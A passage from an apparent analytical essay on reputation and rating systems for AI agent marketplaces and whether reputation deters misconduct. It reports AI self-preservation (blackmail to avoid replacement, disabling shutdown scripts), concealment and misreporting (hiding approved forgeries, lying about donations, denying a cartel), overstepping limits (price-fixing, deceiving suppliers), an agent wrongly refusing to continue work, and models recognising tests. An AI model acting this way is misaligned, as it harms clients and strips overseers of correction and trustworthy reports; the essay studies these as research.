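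Checking the proofs would expose invented ones, but the owner of agent 22 could still hire the agent through a second wallet. The payment would then return to the owner, minus any fees. Faking €10,000 of business would cost €500 if a marketplace keeps 5% of each payment, and almost nothing if no third party takes a share.

Payment data show that a payment may prove little. Shen and colleagues examined one service on Base that handles payments over x402, a protocol that lets agents pay each other in digital dollars. By September it had processed 432,913 payments worth $130,171, and the median payment was about a tenth of a cent. Most of the money moved on a single day in December 2025, when $9,997 passed from address to address and halved at each step. At least 42% of that day's volume was the same dollars counted again. The service carries only part of x402 traffic, but a rule that grants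 one rating per payment would have allowed a rating for each of these transfers.

Xiong and colleagues therefore suggest that a rating's influence should depend on the amount paid, or on a deposit that a dishonest rater forfeits. Someone would then have to decide which ratings are dishonest, and bonds for agents have the same problem.

### Limits per person

Another remedy is to limit the influence of each person or company, however many addresses they use. Xiong and colleagues propose grouping reviewers by their source of funds or by a verified identity, and capping what each group can contribute. They would also extend the ban on rating one's own agent to every wallet the owner has funded.

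Grouping wallets by source of funds works on existing data because nobody had much reason to hide the source. Once the grouping affects scores, a careful cheat would fund each wallet through a different route. Verified identity is harder to evade, and Friedman and Resnick's once-only pseudonyms would protect raters' privacy. But honest clients who don't want to go through verification then couldn't leave ratings, and a record with few raters is easier to distort.

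### Trust that starts from known parties

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) gives up neutrality and limits how much money clients can send to an agent, based on chains of trust that begin with a few parties assumed to be honest. Each link in a chain has a capacity in money. A client can pay an agent only if links with enough free capacity connect them, and the payment reserves that capacity until the client gives feedback.

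Suppose honest parties have only two links to a dishonest owner's agents, of €10,000 each. The owner may register 10,000 more agents and have them vouch for each other for millions, but every payment from an honest client still has to cross one of the two links. So honest clients can have at most €20,000 in payments at risk at any time. Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype with up to 10,000 false identities, and the amount at risk stayed within the limit.

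After good feedback, the reserved capacity is freed and the client's direct link to the agent grows by the amount of the payment. Bad feedback permanently destroys the reserved capacity, so a second danger is that a malicious buyer could leave false complaints to destroy trust between honest parties. Zhang and colleagues limit the damage by capping the length of the chains. If chains have at most four links, a buyer who has paid honest sellers €100 can destroy at most €300 of capacity among honest parties.

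A new agent can buy its first link from one of the trusted parties for a fee equal to the link's capacity, which works like the dues for newcomers. But somebody has to choose the trusted parties, so the market is no longer fully open. Approving each payment also costs 4 to 21 US cents at Ethereum's prices, far more than most x402 payments are worth.

The limit covers only what clients pay the agent. An invoice agent that can move money out of a client's bank account may do much more damage. Capacity also grows with good conduct, as it should. But an owner whose agent does 100 honest jobs at €200 each gains another €20,000 of capacity, and can take that too when the agent eventually cheats. AgentValve makes fake customers useless, but it doesn't stop an agent that serves real customers well before it cheats.

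### When the raters vote

Cairn, a system designed by Chard and colleagues, gives tools and agents scores that fade over time. It treats all raters alike and depends on most of them being honest. In simulations where most raters are honest, an agent's final score differs from its true success rate by less than 0.02 on average. Raters who give every honest agent a zero do little harm until they approach half of all raters, when the system begins to rate nearly every honest agent as untrustworthy.

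A majority of raters is a safeguard only if extra raters are hard to create. Cairn requires a key to submit ratings, so its protection depends on how hard it is to get many keys. On the registries that Xiong and colleagues studied, most reviewers were already suspect.

The simulations also show that clients can leave a record short of information by following it too closely. Chard and colleagues measured how well the scores identify agents that always give wrong answers, using the F1 score, where 1 means that the system catches all of them and flags no others. F1 was 1.00 when clients picked agents at random and 0.94 when they favoured agents in proportion to their scores. It fell to 0.07 when they used only agents above a fixed score and level of confidence, because they never hired the others and so never learned how bad they were. Those clients may have been safe enough, but anyone reading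 the record could no longer tell a bad agent from an untried one.

Agents that worked well at first and then failed every job were caught within the simulated period in 95% of cases. They then lost most of their work, but because old ratings fade, they were eventually hired again and failed more clients before their score dropped a second time.

An agent's popularity can't replace ratings of its work. Chard and colleagues had an AI model rate three comments from each of 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The ratings had almost no correlation with the agents' upvotes or with their karma, the platform's measure of standing. Median karma was 117 for the lowest-rated agents and 116 for the highest-rated. A second AI model largely agreed with the first one's ratings, though both could make the same mistakes.

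### What a good record is worth on eBay

*The Value of Reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment with real customers. An established dealer in vintage postcards sold matched pairs of lots, one under his usual name, which had a long record of praise, and the other under a new name with hardly any record. Since he described, packed and posted both, the record was the main thing that differed. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more when he used his established name.

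That premium gives a seller with a good name a financial reason to stay honest, although 8.1% is modest. A seller with yearly sales of €50,000 would earn about €4,000 more under the good name than under a new one. In a second part of the experiment, one or two bad ratings did not measurably change what buyers would pay a new seller. Buyers may already have expected little from newcomers. If so, a newcomer has little to lose by cheating.

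Even real customers often rate too generously. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied an online labour market where average ratings rose over the years, and they attribute much of the rise to raters who did not want to harm the worker. Once most workers have top marks, anything lower does real damage, so raters feel more pressure to give top marks and the scores become less useful. Automated raters might not inflate scores for this reason, but their owners could have other reasons to be generous, for instance if they sell services to each other.

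### Faults that nobody reports

Even if every rating in a registry came from a real client who reported exactly what it saw, the ratings would cover only what clients can see. If agent 22 approves a forged invoice and nobody notices, the client is satisfied and the job is recorded as a success.

Let f be the share of jobs with a fault and q the share of faults that clients notice. The record shows a fault rate of q · f. An agent with faults in 4% of its jobs, of which clients notice one in ten, gets four bad ratings per 1,000 jobs. An agent with faults in only 0.4% of its jobs has the same record if clients notice every fault. Ratings alone can't distinguish the two agents, because more ratings only make the estimate of q · f more precise.

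Ratings may favour the worse agent. Suppose agent A makes mistakes in 2% of its jobs and always reports them, while agent B makes mistakes in 4% and hides them, so that clients discover only one in ten. Over 1,000 jobs, A collects about 20 bad ratings and B about four. Clients who hire by rating will choose B, and an owner who tunes an agent to improve its ratings will push it towards hiding mistakes too.

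Thoroughly checking a random sample of jobs can correct this, but the sample must be large. If the client checks 50 jobs from each agent, it should expect to find one fault in A's work and two in B's, a difference that could easily be luck. If it checks 500 from each, it should expect 10 faults and 20. The results would be more useful than thousands of ordinary ratings, but a single client has little reason to pay for checks that mainly benefit others.

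### What a thousand clean jobs rule out

Even if clients notice every fault, the earlier limit of about 3 failures in 1,000 after 1,000 clean jobs still assumes that each job fails with the same probability f, independently of the others. The chance of 1,000 successes in a row is then (1 − f) to the power of 1,000, which is 5% when f is about 0.3%. A higher failure rate would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time, which is why the limit has 95% confidence. For n clean jobs, the limit is roughly 3/n.

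An upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate is less reassuring when failures are expensive. If each failure costs €50,000, a 0.3% rate means an average loss of €150 per job. The agent would need about 300,000 clean jobs to lower the limit to one in 100,000. If clients notice only a tenth of all failures, 1,000 clean ratings are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 3%.

A record is also weaker evidence when its tasks aren't independent. If the 1,000 invoices came from ten suppliers who each use one template, an agent that can read a supplier's template will probably get all of that supplier's invoices right. The record is then closer to ten tests than to 1,000, and ten clean tests rule out only failure rates above about 26%.

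The limit also applies only when jobs are similar and the agent's behaviour does not change. An agent that deliberately waits for a larger opportunity breaks both assumptions. Suppose a client thinks that 89% of agents are reliable, 10% are careless and fail one job in 100, and 1% do small jobs perfectly but will steal when a job is big enough. A careless agent would complete 1,000 jobs without a fault only about four times in 100,000, so a clean record of that length almost rules out carelessness. But an agent waiting to steal would have the same record as a reliable one. With careless agents almost ruled out, the client should raise the estimated chance of theft on a big enough job from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 90. On a €100,000 job, that is an expected loss of about €1,100, and another 100,000 clean small jobs would not reduce it.

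### Can the client stage a large job?

Offering an agent a tempting job that is secretly a test is informative only if the agent can't tell the test from a real job, and language models are fairly good at telling them apart. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and others from real use, and asked which were which. Given one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rank the test as the more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 92% for people. Models and people both did better when the transcript showed an agent working with tools than when it showed an ordinary chat.

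Much more capable models have appeared since, so this result probably understates how well current agents can recognise tests. However, it measures only whether a model recognises a test when asked. A model that can do this may not consider whether it is being tested unless prompted, and it may behave the same either way. When an agent behaves well in a recognisable test, the record doesn't show the client whether it did so because it recognised the test or because it generally behaves well.

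Clients can avoid part of the problem by checking a random sample of real jobs, drawn only after the work is complete, so that nothing in a job can reveal whether the client will check it. This works against repeated small overcharges, because an agent that takes a little from many jobs will eventually have one of them sampled. It is of little use against a single large theft, which the client will discover without sampling, but too late to prevent.

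### Why reputations wear out

A last limit concerns the very long run. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) models a long-lived seller who faces a series of short-term buyers. The buyers think the seller may be someone who always works carefully, even when tempted not to. They see only the results, which are an imperfect sign of care because both careful and careless work can turn out well or badly.

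Suppose the owner of agent 22 cares only about profit but has convinced nearly all clients that it always pays for a careful second check. Clients will put one bad result down to chance and hardly change their opinion, so the owner can save money by occasionally skipping the check. If careful work fails in 2% of cases and hurried work in 5%, clients can't tell them apart over 20 jobs. Over 2,000 jobs, though, careful work would produce about 40 failures and hurried work about 100. If the owner keeps skipping checks because clients trust it, the extra failures will eventually end that trust.

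Cripps and colleagues prove that under such conditions buyers eventually learn what kind of seller they face, and the seller can no longer pass as the careful kind. The theorem requires that every result can occur whatever the seller does, and that buyers can tell the seller's actions apart after enough observations. It also covers only conduct that the seller would abandon if buyers already knew its true motives. If high fees make careful work profitable even when buyers know those motives, the theorem does not predict that the seller's reputation must end.

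The result also doesn't specify when a reputation will fade. A reputation may last for thousands of jobs, which can be longer than most agents stay in service. Cripps and colleagues suggest that a reputation lasts only if something keeps renewing doubt about who the seller is. Such doubt is common in agent markets because an agent's owner or model can change at any time.

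## Do language model agents behave better when a record is at stake?

An owner who wants to keep clients has a reason to avoid bad ratings. But the model decides how to handle each invoice, and researchers can test whether the prospect of a bad rating affects that decision.

### Three ways a record can improve conduct

Suppose clients start rating invoice agents, and a year later the agents on the market make fewer mistakes. One possible reason is deterrence. If an agent is told in its input that clients rate each job and that bad ratings lead to less future work, this can make it less likely to skip a check.

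Another possible reason is training. A developer can use ratings to train a model, making it more likely to repeat whatever earned good ratings before. Such a model may check invoices carefully even when nobody will rate the job.

Clients may also have dropped the worse agents, which would improve the average through selection. If half the agents miss 4% of forged invoices and the other half miss 1%, the average miss rate is 2.5%. Once clients drop the worse half, the average falls to 1%, although no agent has changed its behavior.

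Persistent memory matters mainly for deterrence. A model can't weigh a consequence that its input doesn't mention or imply, so something has to carry that information from one session to the next. The agent's own notes can do this, but so can a line in its instructions. Training requires the developer, not the agent, to have a history of past work, and selection requires only the clients to have one.

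If a registry announced that it would delete all ratings and close in a week, agents that had behaved well only because bad ratings deterred them would no longer have a reason to take care. Agents with good habits would carry on behaving well, and bad agents that clients had already dropped would not immediately return.

### Selection among agents that know nothing

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) show in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* how much selection can achieve without deterrence. They put 20 agents in a market for solving arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of currency, earned 100 for every answer, and paid a fine of 500 for every wrong one. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using reworded instructions from one of the five most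 profitable agents.

The agents never learned the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory, yet their accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. An agent that is right 37% of the time loses about 215 units per round on average, so it lasts about five rounds. Only agents that are right more than 80% of the time make a profit, and they can survive without knowing the rule.

Some of the improvement may have come from the rewording. In a neutral version of the experiment, the researchers removed agents at random and copied random survivors, and accuracy still rose to 67%. That rise was not statistically significant, but the gap between 67% and 94% is a safer measure of selection's effect than the full rise from 37% to 94%.

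In another market, agents paid for each token (a word or piece of a word) they produced but faced no penalty for wrong answers. Working through a problem step by step usually improves answers but takes more tokens, so agents that skipped it had an advantage, and accuracy fell to 10%. One surviving set of instructions included the line "You are a silent calculator". Clients who choose the cheapest invoice agent and can't see its errors may get a similar result, even if no agent decides to do careless work.

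An earlier experiment, in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), combined selection with visible records. In each round, a donor decided how much to give a partner, who received twice that amount. Partners never met again, so they couldn't repay each other. But donors could see what their partner had given when it was last a donor, what the recipient of that donation had given before that, and so on, up to three donations back. After 12 rounds, the richer half of the 12 agents survived, and six new agents received the survivors' strategies as advice.

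Over ten generations, only groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became clearly more cooperative. GPT-4o groups became less generous, and Gemini 1.5 Flash groups changed little. Even with Claude, cooperation developed in only three of five runs. In those three, first-generation agents gave away at least half of their resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two.

When Vallinder and Hughes shortened the visible history from three donations to one, cooperation increased less among Claude agents and no longer emerged among Gemini agents. This suggests that the record mattered, but they never removed it. They also can't rule out that Claude tends to write more generous strategies whenever it modifies old ones. The results therefore don't show how much of the cooperation came from deterrence.

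### What happens without the record

Cooperation alone is weak evidence of deterrence, because some models cooperate anyway. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people do in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player earns more in a single round by cheating, but both earn more if neither cheats than if both do.

A model may also react to a partner's history without acting to protect its own. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 never cooperated again with a partner that had cheated once, even though the partner cooperated in every later round. GPT-4 would therefore be an unforgiving client, but the result doesn't show that it would protect its own record.

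A better test compares similar agents with and without a record in a setting where agents can gain by cheating. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, using a system called RepuNet. They gave names and personalities to 20 agents, all running on GPT-4o mini, and told ten to be rational and self-interested and ten to be altruistic. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earned 3 each and two cheats earned 1 each. When a cheat met a cooperator, the cheat earned 5 and the cooperator earned 0.

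After each encounter, agents described and scored their partner's reputation and their own. They could also gossip about the partner and decide whether to deal with it again. Ren and colleagues ran the same comparison in two other situations. In one, agents chose whether to join an energy-saving programme that inconvenienced them but helped the community. In the other, an agent that had received an investment could break its promise about how to share the proceeds. The table shows how often agents cooperated, joined or kept to the agreement over the last five rounds.

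| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputations and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Reputations made a much larger difference than gossip. RepuNet also increased cooperation in more than one model. In the prisoner's dilemma, Qwen3 Plus agents cooperated 95% of the time with RepuNet and 10% without it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents cooperated 95% of the time with it and 25% without it.

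RepuNet seems to have changed how both personality types behaved. Without it, the overall cooperation rate was 9%, so if all agents made equally many choices, even the altruistic ones cooperated at most 18% of the time. On the same assumption, the self-interested ones cooperated at least 86% of the time with RepuNet. The same 20 agents stayed in the game throughout, so the difference can't be due to uncooperative agents dropping out.

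Explanations other than deterrence are possible. Agents with access to reputations could avoid cheats, so they had less need to protect themselves by cheating first. In RepuNet, agents also assessed their own trustworthiness and willingness to help, which may remind a model that others expect it to cooperate. That reminder could improve behavior even if nobody else saw the assessment.

Hu and colleagues object that RepuNet works only because its agents keep their names and configurations and no attacker manipulates the system. Their objection is a good reason not to expect 93% cooperation in an open market, but the experiment can still show how models behave when those conditions hold.

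### Does the prospect of loss matter?

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* comes closer to isolating deterrence. Its agents were told to maximise their own long-term earnings. In each round, a donor chose whether to pay a cost to give its partner a larger benefit. Agents alternated between donor and recipient and never met the same partner twice. In one version, only the two partners knew what the donor had done. In the other, the recipient could post a message about it for everyone to read. Agents in both versions remembered their own encounters, so the comparison varied the public record, not private memory.

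If other agents refuse to help anyone with a bad record, a donor that gives nothing keeps c now but loses b in the next round, when it would have been the recipient. With a discount factor of d, b in the next round is worth d·b now, so giving is at least as good as refusing when d·b ≥ c. Without public messages, later partners never learn what the donor did, so refusing is always better for the donor.

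The researchers tested four reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and four chat models. Without public messages, the reasoning models never donated. With public messages, they donated 69% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. The chat models donated 0% to 36% of the time without messages and 60% to 99% with them.

Two further results make it unlikely that public messages merely reminded the reasoning models to be generous. These models mostly refused to donate when the game had a known end, and they generally donated less when it had no announced end but a lower discount factor. Recipients had the same opportunity to gossip in these games, but the value of the future changed. Some chat models kept donating against their own interest when the game had a known end, so the prospect of loss probably explains less of their behaviour.

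The agents' notes are consistent with a concern for reputation. A reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that donating would build a good reputation and bring it donations later. But a model's explanation may not give the real reason for its choice, so the changes in behaviour are stronger evidence.

A record makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. The 69% figure is for Qwen3-235B, whose five runs varied so much that agents must have donated almost always in some and hardly ever in others. In theory, universal refusal is also stable, because no agent gains by donating if everyone else ignores the messages. The samples were small too, and each agent made only four donation decisions per run, although the game supposedly had no end.

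Agents must also understand the record. When the researchers replaced written messages with a 0 or a 1 without specifying which was good, cooperation dropped sharply. Specifying the meaning helped, but several models still did worse than with written messages. The inconsistent scores in ERC-8004 could cause similar confusion.

The researchers added two agents that never donated and that spread false reports, praising each other and accusing honest agents. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the two attackers, because honest agents checked the accusations against their own experience. An invoice agent's clients may have little experience of their own to check accusations against.

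The experiments differ in how well they separate the record from everything else.

| Study | Comparison without a record? | Did cheating pay in the short run? | Could agents change names? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | No, only a shorter history | Yes | No |
| Ren and colleagues | Yes, but self-assessment and choosing partners by reputation also disappeared | Yes | No |
| *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* | Yes, with private memory unchanged | Yes | No |
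| Pilgrim and colleagues | Agents never saw any record | Only in the sense that careless answers were cheaper in one market | No |

The agents in these experiments couldn't abandon their names, so the results don't show whether models protect a record they can easily replace. Cheating in these games also means openly taking points from a partner, which differs from hiding a mistake in real work.

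### Memory without an audience

An agent's own memory seems to have little effect if nobody else learns what it did. In Ren and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, agents that stored their own experiences but had no reputations or gossip cooperated only 9% of the time. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, reasoning models that remembered their own encounters never donated when recipients couldn't post messages. An agent that remembers treating a partner badly faces no consequences if it will never meet that partner again and no future partner will find out.

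*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* also tested memory more directly by keeping the public messages but removing the reflections that agents normally write and store after each round. The reflections helped some weaker models but were not the main cause of cooperation.

None of these experiments tests memory as a working agent would use it, from one session to the next. Researchers could give an agent that processes invoices a slow check that it can skip with little risk of detection, then compare agents with and without notes from earlier sessions, and with and without public ratings. If the notes made agents more careful only when clients also rated the work, memory would be helping the ratings deter agents from skipping the check. If the notes helped just as much without ratings, the agents would probably be learning to do the job better.

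Anyone who can tamper with an agent's stored memories can change which consequences it expects. For example, a false note that clients no longer read ratings could remove the deterrent even if the real record is intact.

### Does deterrence require suffering?

Hu and colleagues argue that models can't be deterred because they don't suffer and their weights don't change during use. People, by contrast, feel social exclusion. Hu and colleagues cite Eisenberger and colleagues (2003), who found that it activates a brain region also involved in physical pain. They also cite Damasio (1994), who described patients who could still reason but whose social lives fell apart after they lost the bodily feelings that normally guide decisions.

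Hu and colleagues imagine a "virtual jail" in which somebody writes into an agent's input that it has been punished for misconduct. The agent produces apologies and promises to reform, but the next session starts with an empty input that has no record of the punishment. They conclude that punishment can't change the agent, even though the agent can talk about it. They add that agents don't learn from the punishment of others either, because each one works only with its own input.

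But deterrence requires only that choices respond to expected consequences. A chess program doesn't leave its queen where the opponent can take it for free, although it feels nothing and its code stays the same during the game. Likewise, a model with fixed weights can act differently when its input describes different consequences. The reasoning models in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* had the same weights in every version of the game, but they donated often when others could report on them and never when others could not.

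The virtual jail tests whether an agent learns from a past punishment, but deterrence depends on expecting a future one. People who have never been to prison can still avoid crime for fear of it. A model's input has to include the possible punishment each time, so Hu and colleagues are right that the effect doesn't last on its own. An owner can solve this by adding the agent's current ratings to every session. Agents can also learn from a public log what happened to others, as they did from the messages in the donation game.

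Damasio's patients could understand consequences and still fail to act on them. A model might likewise explain correctly why a bad rating would be damaging, then ignore that damage when it acts. We can only find out by observing its behaviour, and the experiments show large differences between models.

Suffering may matter for purposes of punishment other than deterrence, such as retribution, which is also on the list Hu and colleagues take from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Retribution arguably makes sense only if the offender can suffer, but a client who wants invoices checked properly doesn't need retribution. In a survey of 3,559 people by Lima and colleagues (2021), respondents wanted to punish AI systems even though they recognised that this would achieve neither deterrence nor retribution.

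A stronger objection to the reply is that a deployed agent doesn't care about future earnings unless somebody gives it that goal. The agents in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* care about future earnings because they are instructed to maximise them. An owner could tell a deployed agent to protect its ratings, and the agent might then avoid a loss that only the owner would feel. But the owner could also delete that instruction before one very profitable job, because the agent's sensitivity to its record is part of its configuration and is as easy to change as the rest.

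Training could make this sensitivity harder to remove. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) examines whether agents can learn reputation-based cooperation through training alone, whereas *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* starts with already capable models. Those models were probably trained on a lot of text about gossip, reputation and even the donation game. They may respond less reliably to an unfamiliar kind of record, such as a validator's score on a blockchain.

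### Caring about the record or about the work

Suppose the invoice agent realises that it has approved a forged invoice. An agent that cares about the work will tell the client, even though this will lower its rating, while one that cares only about its record will stay silent if the client is unlikely to find out. The two may have behaved identically until then.

In the donation game, the reasoning models gave nothing when recipients couldn't report on them, as agents that care only about the record would. GPT-4o mini still donated 36% of the time in those conditions. An agent that responds less to incentives may therefore be the safer choice for the 380 invoices a day that nobody checks. But the reasoning models had been instructed to pursue their own interest, so the result doesn't show that they would neglect unchecked work for an ordinary client.

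In another variant, donors could lie about what they had done. Strong reasoning models mostly cooperated and told the truth. Some weaker models refused to donate but claimed they had, which lowered their long-term earnings. The strong models may therefore have been honest because it was more profitable.

Training a model to earn good ratings can make the problem worse when raters can't judge the work properly. Hu and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that models trained on people's preferences learn to flatter them, though nobody intends this. Pilgrim and colleagues cite two similar findings. El and Zou (2025) trained agents to win an audience's approval in competitive settings, and the agents also became more harmful. Ying and colleagues (2026) let agents compete for contracts and rewrite their own instructions, and the agents learned to win more contracts by misrepresenting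 their abilities.

In the donation game, the recipient always knew whether a donation had arrived, so donating was the surest way to earn a good record. An agent handling invoices can also earn a good rating by hiding faults, so caring more about its record could make it more careful with visible work and more secretive about the rest.

Researchers could measure how much an agent's good conduct depends on its record by giving it similar jobs with and without a rating and checking all of them in full. If it misses 1% of forged invoices in rated jobs and 5% in unrated ones, its rating is a poor guide to how it will do work that nobody will rate. If it misses 1% in both, the record isn't needed to keep it careful, and clients can rely on its rating more widely. The comparison works only if the agent believes that nobody will check the unrated jobs.

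## Would an agent with something to lose be harder to correct?

An agent that takes care to avoid a bad rating and the loss of future work must value that work. The owner of agent 22 can also take that work away, by switching the agent off, retraining its model, deleting its notes or telling clients about mistakes they missed. The motive that makes the agent careful with clients could therefore also lead it to resist its owner or hide its mistakes.

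### Why an agent might defend its future

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced goal-seeking systems will have certain tendencies, which he called drives, whatever their goals are, unless their designers explicitly counteract them. One of these drives is self-preservation. An agent that has been switched off can do nothing more for its goal, so an agent that foresees this has a reason to stay on, even if it doesn't fear death. It has similar reasons to keep its present goals and gather resources.

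In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though rational agents have default incentives to resist shutdown and changes to their preferences.

Concern for reputation gives an agent a more direct reason to resist being replaced. An agent that only wants a client's invoices to be right has no reason to object if a better agent takes over. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists a similar exception to Omohundro's argument, in which a less capable AI destroys itself to make way for a stronger one with the same goals. The exception doesn't apply to an agent that wants to keep its own clients, because its replacement would get them.

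How strong the incentive to resist is depends on the size of the correction. Take the earlier agent with a rent of 10 per period, a discount factor of 0.95 and a continuation value V of 190. Suppose a correction would cost it c in future income, and it could evade the correction, for example by keeping a hidden copy of notes that its owner wants to delete. With probability p the owner finds out and the agent loses everything. Accepting the correction is at least as good as evading it if

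c ≤ p · V

If the owner discovers one evasion in twenty, the agent loses an average of 9.5 by evading, so it should give up notes worth 5. A good record can therefore make an agent more willing to accept small corrections.

An agent that is shut down loses everything, so c equals V, and the condition holds only if the owner catches every attempt to evade shutdown. Threatening the agent's reputation doesn't help, because the agent is about to lose the value of that reputation anyway. An ordinary last round creates the same problem, but an agent facing shutdown may be able to postpone its last round.

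Raising V, what the agent stands to lose, helps deter theft but also makes avoiding shutdown more valuable to the agent. If clients detect only one theft in twenty, V has to be 1,900 to deter thefts worth 95. A one-in-ten chance of blocking a shutdown is then worth 190 to the agent, compared with 19 when V is 190. Reputation works best on patient agents, which give more weight to later rewards. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to control whether anyone presses its off switch.

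All this shows that an agent could have an incentive to resist correction, but it may not act on it. It may have a trained reluctance to defy its owner that outweighs a modest gain. It may also be unable to resist, for example if it can only read invoices and write to a ledger. The agent also has to regard the loss as its own. When Hao and Ho gave models hypothetical choices, those that identified with their weights mostly accepted shutdown if an identical deployment would take over their work.

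### A mistake that nobody has noticed

Suppose agent 22 finds in its log that it approved a forged invoice last week, and the client hasn't noticed. If the agent reports the mistake, its rating drops and it loses an amount A in future income. If it stays silent, the client finds out with probability q, and then punishes the cover-up as well as the mistake, which costs the agent H. An agent that cares only about its record will report the mistake when

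A < q · H

Suppose an admission costs the agent 40, or four periods' rent, and a discovered cover-up costs the full 190. The agent then gains by reporting the mistake only if the chance of discovery is above 21%. The chance may be that high if the real supplier will soon ask where its money is. But nobody may ever complain about an invoice that was slightly too high. With a 5% chance of discovery, silence costs 9.5 on average, far less than the 40 for admitting the mistake. If discovery would take another twelve periods, the expected cost of silence falls to about 5.

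A long record can encourage an agent to admit its mistakes. One bad rating among 1,000 hardly changes its average, while a proven cover-up could end its business. A new agent with three ratings might lose most of its prospects by admitting a single mistake, so it has more reason to risk keeping quiet.

The owner's reaction can matter more than the rating. If the owner replaces the model after every serious mistake, a model that values its own future loses 190 whether it reports the mistake or is caught hiding it. Staying silent is then the better choice whenever the chance of discovery is below 100%. Owners who want to hear about mistakes should therefore respond less harshly to an honest report than to a discovered cover-up.

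An agent about to retire has no reputational reason to report a mistake or to hide it, so what it does depends on whatever else it values.

### Models that face replacement

In Anthropic's 2025 agentic misalignment experiments, models from several developers handled email for fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the agent learned from the emails that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. Many models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the replacement. The researchers varied whether the agent faced replacement and whether the company's plans conflicted with its assigned goal, and either condition alone led some models to blackmail.

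Critics objected that the scenario gave the agent damaging information and few other ways to respond. Anthropic also acknowledged that the scenario was artificial and said it knew of no such case in real use. The experiments show that a threatened loss can change what a model does, but not how often an ordinary agent would face such a choice or make it the same way.

In another 2025 experiment, the research organisation Palisade Research had models work through a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models received a message that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next problem. Some OpenAI models disabled the shutdown script and carried on. Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that the instruction to finish the problems conflicted with the instruction to allow the shutdown. When they told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models stopped resisting.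 Palisade later found that some models from other developers still resisted under clearer instructions.

These models had no clients or rating to protect, yet a task of a few minutes was apparently enough to make some of them resist, perhaps because of how they interpreted their instructions. Nobody seems to have repeated either experiment to compare agents with and without a track record, which would show whether reputation makes resistance more common.

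### A simulated year in business

Longer simulations give an agent something closer to a business of its own. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had models run a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, ordered stock by email and could keep notes in three kinds of memory store.

The early models did little to defend their businesses. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly concluded that its orders had arrived and that it couldn't stock the machine. It declared the business closed and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a financial crime. It then refused an automated prompt to continue, although it still had $476.

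The simulation also gave the agents no reason to care about their reputation with customers. Sales depended on prices, the weather, the day and the choice of products, but not on how the agent had treated anyone before.

Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, later released a harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*. A model runs the business for a simulated year, and its score is the money in its account at the end. Suppliers may try to cheat it or go out of business. According to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the model is told to "do whatever it takes" to maximise that balance.

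Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes what Claude Opus 4.6 did under these conditions in early 2026. It finished with just over $8,000 on average. In a version with competitors, it organised a price cartel and sent rivals to expensive suppliers, and several simulated months later it denied having done so. Radio Royal's *Claude Opus 4.6* adds that the model promised a customer a refund for an out-of-date Snickers, then considered keeping the money because "every dollar matters".

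The denial shows that an agent in a long-running relationship can hide something it did earlier, though this agent's motive may just have been the profit it was told to pursue. Petersson thinks an agent can misbehave without being told to. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), he compares this to tax fraud, where an ordinary wish to keep more money can tempt people to break the rules.

### Good conduct that depends on getting caught

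Claude Opus 4.8, tested in May 2026, behaved better than earlier models but earned less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found price-fixing, but none of the earlier models' lies about refunds or pressure on competitors. When Opus 4.8 declined to do something unethical, its written reasoning was usually about the consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had referred to ethics more often. Before one price-fixing deal, Opus 4.8 considered whether other agents could report it for collusion, concluded that the rules didn't forbid the deal, and went ahead.

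This is how an agent would behave if it were good only because it feared punishment. But Andon Labs infers the motive from the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect its real reasons.

The next model, Claude Fable 5, lied to a supplier about a cheaper competing offer and called price-fixing unethical before proposing it. In another set of business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. But Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that the model's limits depend more on how easily others could detect an act than on how harmful it is. Alternatively, the model could have learned separate rules for fraud and bargaining.

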